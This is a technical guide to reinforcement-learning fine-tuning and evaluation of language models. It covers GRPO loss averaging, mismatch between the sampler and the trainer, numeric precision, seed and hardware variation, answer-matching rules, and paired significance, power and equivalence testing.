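### Averaging the loss per response or per token

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so the rule for averaging the loss determines how much long and short responses count. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes three rules. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens of each response and then over responses. DAPO, a later variant, averages over all tokens at once. Dr. GRPO, another variant, divides by a fixed maximum length.

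Suppose a group has one correct answer of 100 tokens with an advantage of +1, and one wrong answer of 400 tokens with an advantage of −1. The fixed length is 1,000.

| Rule | Weight per token, correct | Weight per token, wrong | Total weight, correct | Total weight, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per response (GRPO) | 0.005 | 0.00125 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Per token (DAPO) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
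| Fixed length (Dr. GRPO) | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.2 |

Averaging per response gives each token of the long wrong answer a quarter of the weight of a token in the short correct one. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that long wrong answers therefore receive a smaller penalty per token than short wrong ones. The averaging can make responses longer or shorter. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that it favors short responses among correct answers and long ones among wrong answers, so a model that is mostly right drifts toward shorter responses. The paper considers the effect minor in GRPO, where correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses.

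Averaging per token removes that distortion but gives the wrong answer four times the total weight of the correct one. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) finds that wrong answers are generally much longer, which biases the whole update toward suppressing text. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) concludes that neither rule is fully satisfactory. Dr. GRPO keeps the same 1:4 ratio within this group, but its divisor doesn't change with the lengths in each batch. It also drops the division by the standard deviation, which makes the gradients noisier.

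The code may not apply the averaging rule that its name suggests. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which trained a medical model with per-token averaging over each local batch, reports that the loss varied with the local batch size. If the two answers in the example are in separate micro-batches, the gradient-accumulation error known from SFT changes the per-token weights to 0.005 and 0.00125, and the run goes back to averaging per response without warning. *What Broke & Why* reports that three common libraries, TRL, veRL and Open-R1, have different defaults, so stating only that a run used GRPO does not identify its loss.

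### When the sampler and the trainer disagree

Reinforcement-learning code usually runs two programs on the same weights. An inference program such as vLLM samples the responses quickly, and a separate trainer computes the gradients. These programs round numbers differently and add them in different orders, so they compute different probabilities for the same token.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) gives an example from Qwen3 8B. After "The problem states", the sampler produced "that", while the trainer's most likely token was a colon with a line break, with probability 0.56. Average differences were small, but the largest was close to 1 nat, or a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

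To test whether this matters, the researchers wrote a sampler, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's exactly. They used REINFORCE to train Qwen3 30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only some of its parts for each token. The validation reward peaked at about 0.29 and then fell to 0.07 with vLLM, but rose to 0.53 with VeXact.

PPO and GRPO need each token's old probability to compute their ratio, and code can either recompute that probability in the trainer or take it from the sampler. In GRPO runs with Qwen3 1.7B, the training reward fell with both choices, while VeXact held it at about 0.93. The reward fell to 0.40 with recomputed probabilities, partly recovered and then collapsed to almost zero. It dropped to about 0.4 with the sampler's probabilities. In the recomputed run, the estimated KL divergence stayed nearly flat while the reward was already falling, so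 a normal KL curve does not rule out this problem.

#### Importance weights and FP16

Importance weighting multiplies each token's gradient by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the sampler's. For example, a token with probability 0.4 under the trainer and 0.2 under the sampler counts double. A cap on the weight keeps a few extreme tokens from dominating. Weighting whole responses is more accurate in principle but much noisier, because the per-token ratios multiply. A log-probability difference of 0.001 nats per token, always in the same direction, becomes a factor of about 3,000 over 8,000 tokens.

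Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, reduced the mismatch itself by switching the number format from BF16 (bfloat16) to FP16. Both formats use 16 bits, but FP16 uses three more of them for precision, so its steps are eight times finer. In their measurements, the mismatch over whole responses was about 24 times smaller. FP16 has a narrower range, so it requires loss scaling, a standard option that keeps small gradients from rounding to zero.

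They tested this on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved 20 to 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% training accuracy. The accuracies below are peak values from runs in veRL.

| Method | Format | Peak training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO (Dr. GRPO version) | BF16 | 73% | Collapsed |
| GRPO with capped token weights | BF16 | 82% | Collapsed |
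| GRPO with response weights, large ones dropped | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Policy gradient with response weights | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

Qi and colleagues found that the differences between methods almost disappeared once every method ran in FP16. A new reinforcement-learning method that beats GRPO in BF16 may therefore do so because it tolerates rounding errors better. Before these runs, they had to fix a bug in veRL's implementation of Dr. GRPO.

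FP16 helped far less in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which trained three mixture-of-experts models on GSM8K with three seeds each. FP16 raised the five-benchmark average by less than 0.3 points on all three models. The uncorrected runs still finished above the base models, so FP16 had no collapse to prevent. Finer rounding also cannot guarantee that the training and inference programs activate the same experts, and many of the largest differences between the programs arose when they activated different ones.

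Yu and colleagues' method, CIS, lowers the cap on a token's weight as the model's confidence in the token rises. It had the highest average on all three models, but its lead depends partly on tuning. On Qwen1.5-MoE, CIS scored 34.78% at its chosen threshold and between 32.53% and 34.08% at the other positive ones. IcePop, an older method that ignores tokens with extreme ratios, scored 34.18%, which is higher than CIS at any of those other thresholds. The lead is convincing only if Yu and colleagues searched for IcePop's limits in a similar way.

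#### Rounding errors and old weights

Many systems save time by letting the sampler use old weights while the trainer keeps updating the model. In *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Zhou and Lan (2026) separate this lag from rounding errors. The lag grows with each update, while rounding errors stay about the same size during training. They trained Qwen3 0.6B on a number puzzle for 40 steps. The score centering method in the table subtracts the average gradient direction that the sampler's errors would cause.

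| Correction | Accuracy, low-precision sampler | Accuracy, old weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4 | 0.2 |
| Capped token weights | 43.2 | 20.9 |
| Score centering | 46.5 | 12.2 |
| Both | 46.0 | 32.0 |

The model reached 46.5% without low precision or an out-of-date sampler. Score centering alone fully repaired the damage from low precision but did worse than capped weights when the sampler was out of date. A correction that works in one system can therefore fail in another, so a paper should report how often the sampler receives new model weights.

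Sampling settings can also create a mismatch. Top-p sampling removes unlikely tokens before drawing one, so it doesn't draw tokens with the model's original probabilities. Sampling at a temperature of 1 without top-p avoids this.

### Checks before comparing with DPO

Any comparison of RL with DPO needs a shared checkpoint and an iterative DPO run. The reward model should also train on the same preference pairs as DPO. The following checks catch most of the faults above.

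| Check | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Recompute token probabilities in the trainer before the first update | Every ratio is 1; otherwise dropout may be on |
| Print the reward of each token for 20 responses | The reward model's score is on the EOS token only |
| Compare scores of finished SFT samples with the fixed reward for unfinished ones | Nearly all finished samples score higher |
| Process a short and a long response together, then in separate micro-batches | The gradient stays the same |
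| Log the mean and largest difference between sampler and trainer | Neither grows during training |
| Train on problems the model solves 20 to 80% of the time | Training accuracy passes 95% |

The last check, which Qi and colleagues used, needs problems with checkable answers, but it can expose a broken baseline before anyone compares that baseline with DPO.

An invented record of a GRPO baseline might read: "We sampled 8 responses per prompt at temperature 1.0, without top-p sampling. We averaged the loss per token over the full batch and included a KL penalty in the reward, using the $k_1$ estimator and a beta of 0.05. The sampler and trainer both used FP16, and we updated the sampler's weights every step. We capped per-token importance weights at 2. The 0.4% of responses that did not finish received a score of −6."

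## Measuring variation from seeds, hardware and decoding

Training a model again with the same method and settings usually changes its score slightly, and testing the same model again can too. Researchers need to know how large these differences are to interpret a gain of one or two points. Some of the variation comes from random choices during training, and some comes from randomly sampling answers. Rounding can also change the score when the same weights run on different hardware or at a different batch size. Repeating an evaluation measures only the variation from sampling and rounding, so measuring the variation between training runs requires training the model again.

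### Training again with another seed

Li retrained Qwen 2.5 1.5B Instruct with three seeds per method. The seed set the order of the training data. The table gives GSM8K accuracy, and the means and standard deviations exclude the original run.

| Method | Original run | Seed 42 | Seed 123 | Seed 456 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 54.66 | 53.90 | 55.19 | 53.98 | 54.36 | 0.59 |
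| IPO | 52.39 | 52.54 | 52.16 | 52.01 | 52.24 | 0.22 |
| KTO | 51.71 | 51.33 | 53.22 | 48.90 | 51.15 | 1.77 |
| DPO | 51.18 | 49.58 | 49.43 | 48.22 | 49.08 | 0.61 |
| SimPO | 43.44 | 36.85 | 38.06 | 41.09 | 38.67 | 1.78 |

At 3B, DPO had a standard deviation of 2.01 points, from two runs that scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li suggests that training may be less stable at this size, but two runs are too few to show that. The reported standard deviations use a divisor of $n$, the number of runs, which understates the spread in small samples. Dividing by $n-1$ instead raises DPO's figure from 0.61 to 0.75 at 1.5B and from 2.01 to 2.84 at 3B. If scores are normally distributed, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is 0.4 to 4.7 points at 1.5B and 1.3 to 91 points at 3B.

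### The seed that never reached the data

In the original runs, a bug in Li's code kept the training seed from changing the order of the training examples. PyTorch's `DistributedSampler` shuffles the examples and divides them among the GPUs using its own seed, which is 0 by default, and the code did not pass the training seed to it. Fine-tuning starts from an existing checkpoint, so there were no random initial weights to vary either. Runs labelled with seeds 42, 123 and 456 therefore made identical updates, and DPO at 1.5B scored exactly 51.18% three times. The only exception was IPO at 0.5B, where one seed gave 34.19% and the others 34.65%, a difference of six questions.

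A reader could easily mistake the resulting standard deviation of zero for evidence that the method is very stable. After fixing the bug, Li retrained all five methods at 1.5B. DPO's original score was at least 1.6 points higher than any of its three new scores, and the gap between IPO and DPO grew from 1.2 to 3.2 points. The original run still counts as a fourth data order, and including it raises DPO's standard deviation from 0.75 to 1.2 points.

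At 3B, the DPO score for seed 42 is the same before and after the fix, although the corrected code should have used a new data order. The table may therefore include the old run. That run would still differ from the seed-123 run in data order, so the four-point gap between them is still useful evidence of training variation.

The bug also casts doubt on the comparison of 20 DPO variants with five seeds each. For 12 of the variants, the final training losses were identical across the five seeds, which Li attributes to the same sampler behaviour. Yet accuracy varies for every variant in the results, with standard deviations from 0.60 to 5.13 points.

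If identical losses mean identical weights, the five scores for each of those 12 variants come from effectively one trained model, and their spread comes from evaluation alone. That is hard to believe, because Li used greedy decoding, and identical models in the main comparison almost always had identical scores. Even if the 12 were the variants with the smallest spreads, one of them would have a standard deviation of 2.41 points. The other possibility is that the weights differed even though the logged losses were identical. Li doesn't name the 12 variants, so readers can't tell from the published results which explanation is right. Until someone compares the checkpoints, these spreads, including the 2.27 points for DPO, are poor estimates of training variation.

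Two checks catch this kind of bug. Before training, researchers can print the IDs of the first few batches for two seeds and confirm that they differ. After training, they can compare hashes of the final weights, and if the hashes match, the second run was a copy of the first.

### Sampling the answers again

A model that samples its answers gets a different score each time, and scores vary most on small benchmarks. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested many reasoning models with repeated sampling. The table gives their results for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, with three sampling seeds for MATH500 and ten for each of the other benchmarks. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions.

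| Benchmark | Questions | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across sampling seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30 | 28.7 | 4.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 22.3 | 5.2 |
| AMC 2023 | 40 | 71.5 | 3.9 |
| MATH500 | 500 | 84.9 | 0.3 |

If the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and a benchmark has $n$ questions, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(1-p_i)}\;\le\;\frac{0.5}{\sqrt{n}}$$

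Sampling alone can produce a standard deviation of at most 9.1 points on a benchmark with 30 questions and 2.2 points on one with 500. Hochlehnert and colleagues describe standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15 exceeds both limits, so it is probably the gap between the best and worst seeds.

Averaging ten runs reduces a standard deviation of 4.8 points to a standard error of 1.5, and "A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning" recommends at least ten seeds for small benchmarks such as AIME 2024. The paper used such averages to retest models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from the same 1.5B model. The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15%, but in the retest their three models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the starting model. DeepScaleR kept a clear gain, scoring 37.0%.

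The retest repeated only the sampling, because each published model comes from a single training run. The retest shows that the DeepScaleR model is better than its starting checkpoint, but another training run of the same recipe might gain more or less.

### Running the same weights on other hardware

Greedy decoding uses no random sampling, but its output can still change between runs because computers round numbers. BF16 can represent 1 and about 1.0078 but nothing between them, so it rounds any value in that gap to one of the two. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect with the sum of 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.

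| Order of addition | First step | Final result in BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| (0.0016 + 0.0027) + 1 | 0.0043 | 1.0043, rounded to 1.0078 |
| (0.0016 + 1) + 0.0027 | 1.0016, rounded to 1 | 1.0027, rounded to 1 |

A language model adds thousands of numbers at every layer, and a GPU divides the work among many processors. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes how the batch size can change the order of the additions. With one request, the GPU may split a sum of four numbers between two processors and compute $(a+b)+(c+d)$. With four requests, there is enough work for each processor to handle whole sums, so it computes each one as $((a+b)+c)+d$.

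Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* attributes variation in a language model's output to changes in batch size. A server groups requests into batches as they arrive, so one user's batch size depends on the other users. The paper reports that a common explanation, parallel processors finishing in an unpredictable order, doesn't apply to text generation, where repeating exactly the same batch gives exactly the same result.

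These tiny differences can change which token a model picks when two tokens are almost equally likely. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% in one run. In another run, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% compared with 46.64% for "know". Every later token depends on this choice, so the rest of the two answers can differ as well.

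Thinking Machines Lab sent Qwen3 235B the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times with greedy decoding and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, which began Feynman's birthplace, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size to measure how much accuracy varied. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 combinations, in points, for BF16 and for FP32 (float32), which rounds much more finely.

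| Model | AIME 2024, BF16 | AIME 2024, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

The first two models write long chains of reasoning, so small differences have more chances to change a token. On AIME 2024, the first model's score varied more under greedy decoding than the 6.3 points Hochlehnert and colleagues found across sampling seeds, so greedy decoding did not make it more reliable. For ordinary instruction-tuned models, a variation of about one point on MATH500 is still as large as many published gains.

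Rounding seems to matter less when researchers average many sampled answers. With 16 samples per AIME question, Yuan and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.7 points across six set-ups in BF16 and attributed most of it to limited precision. But sampling alone would produce a standard deviation of about $6.3/\sqrt{16} = 1.6$ points, and the standard deviation in FP32 was still 1.2 points. With 64 samples, scores varied more in FP32 than in BF16 (0.74 against 0.37 points).

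Sampling noise can also look like a hardware effect. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for an Open-RS model and 6 points for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B. If each 7B score was an average of ten seeds, as in most of their AIME experiments, the lowest and highest of five such averages would differ by about 4.6 points from sampling alone. The 6-point difference is therefore weak evidence that the cluster mattered.

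The number format should also stay the same throughout a comparison. Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* that one model gives different greedy answers in BF16 and FP16 on the same GPU.

### The cost of repeatable answers

Batch-invariant code adds numbers in the same order at every batch size. With it, all 1,000 Feynman answers were identical. It is slower because it can't always split each sum in the fastest way.

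| Test | Ordinary code | Batch-invariant code |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines Lab: 1,000 short answers from Qwen3 8B | 26 seconds | 42 seconds (55 before optimization) |
| Zhao and colleagues: one decoding step for 32 requests to Qwen3 235B | 19.4 ms | 88.4 ms |

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic inference slowed the inference program SGLang by 34% on average. The slowdown can also affect other users of a shared server. In a test from *LLM-42* (2026), adding one request that needed a repeatable answer forced the whole batch through the slower code and cut throughput by 56%.

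CoRun, proposed by Zhao and colleagues, instead fills every decoding batch to a fixed size with dummy requests and processes each prompt separately. It can keep using most ordinary GPU code, which treats every position in a fixed-size batch alike. With CoRun, the decoding step above took 32.6 ms. This approach suits large evaluations but wastes work when few requests are active. Running everything in FP32 is simpler but, according to Yuan and colleagues, doubles both memory use and inference time compared with BF16.

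Researchers should test a deterministic mode on their own model before relying on it. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested four deterministic configurations of vLLM and SGLang by comparing next-token scores bit by bit. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four matched in all 784 comparisons. On Gemma 3 4B, all four had mismatches in every type of test, including changes in batch size. A mismatch in the last bit does not always change a token, but it means the mode does not guarantee identical output. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* points out that even with batch-invariant code, results still differ between runs on different numbers of GPUs.

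Deterministic inference makes one model's score repeatable, but it doesn't remove chance from comparisons between training methods. Two trained models have slightly different weights, which can tip near-ties between tokens just as rounding does. Part of the gap between their scores can therefore still be due to chance, and repeating the evaluation will reproduce that part exactly. It is usually better to use the extra computing time to sample more answers. Deterministic inference is most useful for debugging, where any change in the output should have an identifiable cause.

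### Temperature and token limits

Published evaluations of reasoning models use very different decoding settings. In a list compiled by Hochlehnert and colleagues, temperatures range from 0 to 0.7, token limits from 3,000 to 32,768, and the number of answers per question from 1 to 64. In their experiments, varying the temperature from 0 to 1 changed accuracy by up to 15 points, and varying top-p changed it by up to 8. Higher temperatures tended to give better peak accuracy but more variation between seeds.

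Some researchers recommend finding the best temperature for each model, since one shared value may suit some models better than others. But choosing it on the test benchmark inflates the score. If 11 temperatures are equally good and the average score at each has a standard error of 1.5 points, picking the highest inflates the result by about 2.4 points on average. Researchers should choose the temperature on separate questions and try the same values for the baseline as for the new method.

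A low token limit cuts off long answers before they reach a result, which penalizes methods that make a model write more. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that answers close to the limit of about 32,000 tokens were almost always wrong, but longer answers were more often wrong even when they were complete, so a higher limit will not fix all of them. Reporting the share of truncated answers for each method shows whether the limit could explain a gap in scores between methods.

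### Strict and flexible answer matching

Changing the rule that extracts the final answer can affect a result more than any change of seed. For GSM8K, the evaluation program that Li used has a strict rule, which accepts a number only after a particular marker, and a flexible rule, which takes the last number in the text. The scores below come from the original runs, which used full fine-tuning at 3B and LoRA at 7B.

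| Model | 3B, strict | 3B, flexible | 7B, strict | 7B, flexible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10.69 | 62.93 | 75.82 | – |
| SFT | 18.04 | 44.28 | 76.42 | 80.29 |
| DPO | 16.45 | 42.91 | 83.85 | 84.99 |
| SimPO | 6.90 | 40.56 | 85.82 | 80.97 |

At 3B, SFT appears to improve the model by 7 points under strict matching but harm it by 19 under flexible matching. The flexible scores suggest that training taught the model the expected format while making it worse at solving the problems. At 7B, SimPO leads DPO by 2.0 points under strict matching but trails it by 4.0 under flexible matching, so Li's advice to prefer SimPO at this size depends on the matching rule.

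Flexible matching makes mistakes too. SimPO's 7B model scored lower with it, which can happen if a model gives the right answer after the marker and then keeps writing. In "#### 18. She has 3 eggs left.", the strict rule extracts 18 and the flexible rule extracts 3. Researchers should report both scores and read a sample of the answers where the two rules differ. For mathematical expressions, Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend a checker that recognizes equivalent forms, such as 1/2 and 0.5.

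### The choice of judge

Chat benchmarks use a language-model judge instead of a matching rule. Mahadik and colleagues had two judges score the same saved responses, so only the judge differed between the two rankings of DPO configurations. The rankings were mostly alike, but the judges could still share a bias, such as a preference for longer answers.

A judge on a shared server can also return different verdicts for the same answer at temperature 0, because its batch size depends on other users' requests. Scoring the same few hundred answers twice shows how often this happens.

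### A procedure for measuring each source

Researchers should save every generated answer with its sampling seed so they can test the matching rule and the judge without generating new answers.

| Source | What to repeat | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Train each method with five seeds | The batches and final weights differ between seeds |
| Sampling | Evaluate each checkpoint with at least ten sampling seeds on benchmarks of 30 to 40 questions, or three on larger ones | The answers differ between seeds |
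| Hardware | Run one checkpoint with greedy decoding at two batch sizes and on every type of GPU in the study | How many answers and how many scores change |
| Matching rule | Score the saved answers with both rules | The ranking of the methods stays the same |
| Judge | Score the saved answers twice with one judge and once with another | How many verdicts change |

Sampling seeds can fail in much the same way as training seeds. SGLang's deterministic mode uses a sampling seed of 42 by default, according to *Deterministic Inference*. Someone who requests 16 answers to the same question without setting different seeds may therefore get 16 copies of one answer. Setting `VLLM_BATCH_INVARIANT=1` turns on vLLM's batch-invariant mode, according to *Batch Invariance*.

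The spread between trained models includes sampling noise, which researchers can subtract. If they evaluate each model with $k$ sampling seeds, then

$$\text{training variance} = \text{variance of the models' average scores} - \frac{\text{sampling variance}}{k}$$

Suppose a model is trained five times and each run is evaluated with four sampling seeds. The runs' average scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and scores for the same run have a standard deviation of 2.0 points across sampling seeds. The training variance is then $1.5^2 - 2.0^2/4 = 1.25$, so the standard deviation from training alone is about 1.1 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the training variation is too small to detect with this design.

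With the same numbers, doubling the training runs reduces the error more than doubling the sampling seeds. The mean over all five runs has a standard error of $1.5/\sqrt{5}$, or 0.67 points. Doubling the sampling seeds to eight lowers it to 0.59, while doubling the training runs to ten lowers it to 0.47. With only five training runs, the standard error cannot fall below 0.5, however many sampling seeds are added.

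## Testing whether a difference is real

Suppose a new method scores 53% on GSM8K and DPO scores 50%. The gap could come from the particular questions in the benchmark, one lucky training run, or a search that kept the best of many configurations, and each of these possibilities needs a different check.

### What a benchmark's error bar covers

Evaluation programs often print a standard error next to an accuracy. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of similar questions. For an accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions,

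$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval is the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. On GSM8K's 1,319 questions, an accuracy of 50% has a standard error of 1.4 points. The interval of 47.3% to 52.7% shows how the same trained model might score on other questions of the same kind. It does not cover what would happen if researchers trained the model again.

The formula also assumes that the questions are independent, but ten questions about one passage carry less information than ten unrelated questions. When Miller accounted for such groups, the standard error became 1.9 times as large on MGSM, which repeats mathematics questions in several languages, and three times as large on DROP, a reading test. Repeated answers to a question also form a group, so researchers who sample 16 answers per question should average them for each question before computing the standard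 error. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) argues that standard intervals understate the uncertainty on benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions.

Retraining a model with a different seed can change its benchmark score more than testing it on a new sample of questions would. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) fine-tuned models to reason in Greek. They trained one configuration with three different seeds and got scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The benchmark's error bar of ±3.4 points implies a standard error of only about 1.7 points from the choice of questions. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest seeds was larger than every difference between training recipes that they had been trying to explain.

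### Comparing two models on the same questions

The following invented counts show how two models might answer GSM8K.

| | New method correct | New method wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DPO correct | 560 | 100 |
| DPO wrong | 140 | 519 |

The new method scores 53.1% and DPO 50.0%. Treating the two scores as independent gives the difference a standard error of $\sqrt{1.38^2 + 1.37^2}$, or 1.95 points, and an interval of −0.8 to 6.8. A paired comparison uses the fact that both models answered the same questions. If only the new method is right on $b$ questions and only DPO is right on $c$,

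$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 1.17 points and an interval of 0.7 to 5.3, which excludes zero. Pairing reduces the standard error because models trained from the same checkpoint tend to get the same questions wrong. For scores other than right or wrong, Miller calculates the standard error by taking the difference on each question and dividing the standard deviation of these differences by $\sqrt{n}$.

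On a small benchmark, an exact McNemar test is safer. It uses only the 240 questions on which the models disagree. If the models were equally good, these questions would split between them like fair coin flips, and the p-value is the probability of a split at least as uneven as 140 to 100, about 0.012.

Published papers rarely include the per-question results needed to compute a paired standard error, but readers can approximate it. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that the paired standard error is usually close to the standard error of one model's score. Two models near 50% on GSM8K would therefore need to differ by about 2.7 points for the difference to be significant. Averaging several answers per question lowers this threshold. Wang estimates that the smallest significant difference on HumanEval's 164 problems is 11 points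 without pairing, 8 with pairing, and 2 to 4 with both pairing and averaging.

### From two checkpoints to two methods

A paired test over questions compares two trained models, and its result may not hold for the methods that produced them. Hoque and Hossain (2026), in *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks*, trained a model to pick the one true statement about an image. Increasing the training set from 2,000 to 2,348 examples cut the error rate from 4.9% to 3.9%, and the paired interval for the improvement, 0.1 to 2.0 points, excluded zero. When they trained both versions again with three new seeds, the average error rates were 3.97% and 4.03%, so the improvement had disappeared.

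Wang points out that training with many seeds but testing on one fixed set of questions doesn't measure how the result would change with other questions.

*The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) introduces the Multi-Bootstrap, which accounts for variation across both training runs and test questions. It resamples the runs and the questions with replacement, then computes the difference between the two methods' average scores, using the same resampled questions for both. Repeating this thousands of times gives a distribution of differences, and the middle 95% of them form a confidence interval.

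Resampling seeds works poorly with very few runs. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) resampled seeds as well as prompts, which widened the intervals, but it had only three seeds to draw from. Adding more questions cannot make up for having too few seeds. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning with random rewards, therefore counts training seeds as its independent observations, even though each evaluation has 200 questions.

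That study pairs runs by seed and tests the differences by flipping their signs in every possible combination. Five pairs have only 32 combinations, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/32, or about 0.06, and a test with five seeds can never reach p < 0.05.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Li compared 19 variants against DPO. If none of them truly differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. The Bonferroni correction keeps this chance at or below 5% by dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which gives $0.05/19 = 0.0026$. This limit holds even though the 19 tests share the same DPO runs and so are not independent.

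Holm's correction gives the same protection and misses fewer real differences. It applies the strictest threshold only to the smallest p-value, then $0.05/18 \approx 0.0028$ to the next, and so on until a test fails. In Li's results, SimPO scores well below DPO and passes the first step. ORPO has the next smallest p-value, 0.0134, which is far above 0.0028, so both corrections lead to the same conclusion.

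### The smallest difference a study can detect

A strict threshold makes real differences harder to find. The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference of a given size, and researchers often aim for 80%. For two methods with $n$ runs each and a standard deviation of $s$ between runs, the smallest difference detectable with 80% power is approximately

$$\Delta = (z_{\alpha/2} + 0.84)\; s\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

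where $z_{\alpha/2}$ is 1.96 for a threshold of 0.05 and 3.01 for 0.0026. DPO's five runs had a standard deviation of 2.27 points, so the standard error of a difference is $2.27\sqrt{2/5}$, or 1.44 points, if the other method varies as much. Multiplying by 3.85 gives 5.5 points.

The true figure is higher because the formula assumes the standard deviation is known. With five runs per method, a t-test accounts for the error in estimating it, which raises the critical value at this threshold from 3.01 to 4.30.

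| Threshold | Normal approximation | t-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05, one comparison | 4.0 points | 4.6 points |
| 0.0026, 19 comparisons | 5.5 points | 7.7 points |

Li states that the design has 80% power to detect a difference of 1.0 point, and equates this with an effect size (Cohen's $d$) of 0.8 standard deviations. But 0.8 of DPO's standard deviation is 1.8 points. Five runs per method are also too few to detect an effect of that size reliably, since they give about 20% power at a significance threshold of 0.05 and 2% at 0.0026. Reaching 80% power takes 26 runs per method, even at the uncorrected threshold of 0.05.

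The seed bug makes 2.27 points a doubtful estimate of training variation. But even if we instead use the 0.75 points from Li's three corrected DPO runs, the smallest detectable difference would be about 2.6 points.

ORPO's lead of 4.1 points is well below what the design could reliably detect. If the lead were real and both methods varied as much as DPO, the test would detect it about one time in five. ORPO's own runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.60 points, which gives an ordinary 95% interval for its lead of 1.3 to 6.9 points. Adjusting for 19 comparisons widens the interval to about −2 to 10. The wider interval includes both no advantage for ORPO and a larger advantage than most papers report, so the lack of a significant winner does not show that the methods perform equally well.

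A study of this kind can gain statistical power with few extra runs by repeating the DPO baseline more often, because DPO appears in every comparison. With 20 runs of DPO and five of each variant, the smallest detectable difference falls from 7.7 to about 4.9 points if all methods vary equally. This adds 15 runs to Li's 100.

### Showing that two methods perform the same

To support a claim that two methods are equally good, researchers need an equivalence test. They first choose the largest difference that would not matter in practice, such as 1 point, and then test whether the data rule out a larger difference in either direction. At a significance level of 0.05, this means checking that the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely between −1 and 1. Researchers can also use the Multi-Bootstrap for this, since Sellam and colleagues allow tests against thresholds other than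 zero.

In Li's table, the hinge loss came closest to DPO, with a difference of 0.11 points and a p-value of 0.94. The 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to 2.9 points, so despite the high p-value, the result does not establish that the two losses are within 2 points of each other.

With a standard deviation of 2.27 points, an equivalence test with a 1-point margin needs about 90 runs per method for 80% power, assuming the methods are truly equal. A 2-point margin needs about 23. With a standard deviation of 0.75 points, 10 or 11 runs per method are enough for the 1-point margin. Researchers have to choose the margin before seeing the results; otherwise they can pick one just wide enough to pass.

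### Why the winner of a search needs new runs

Chance inflates the best score in any hyperparameter search, just as it can create a gain when methods are tuned unequally. If a search covers 27 equally good configurations (three learning rates, three betas and three numbers of epochs) and chance gives their scores a standard deviation of 1 point, the best will on average look 2.0 points better than the mean. Averaging the top three scores reduces this inflation only to about 1.6 points, because those scores were also selected for being high.

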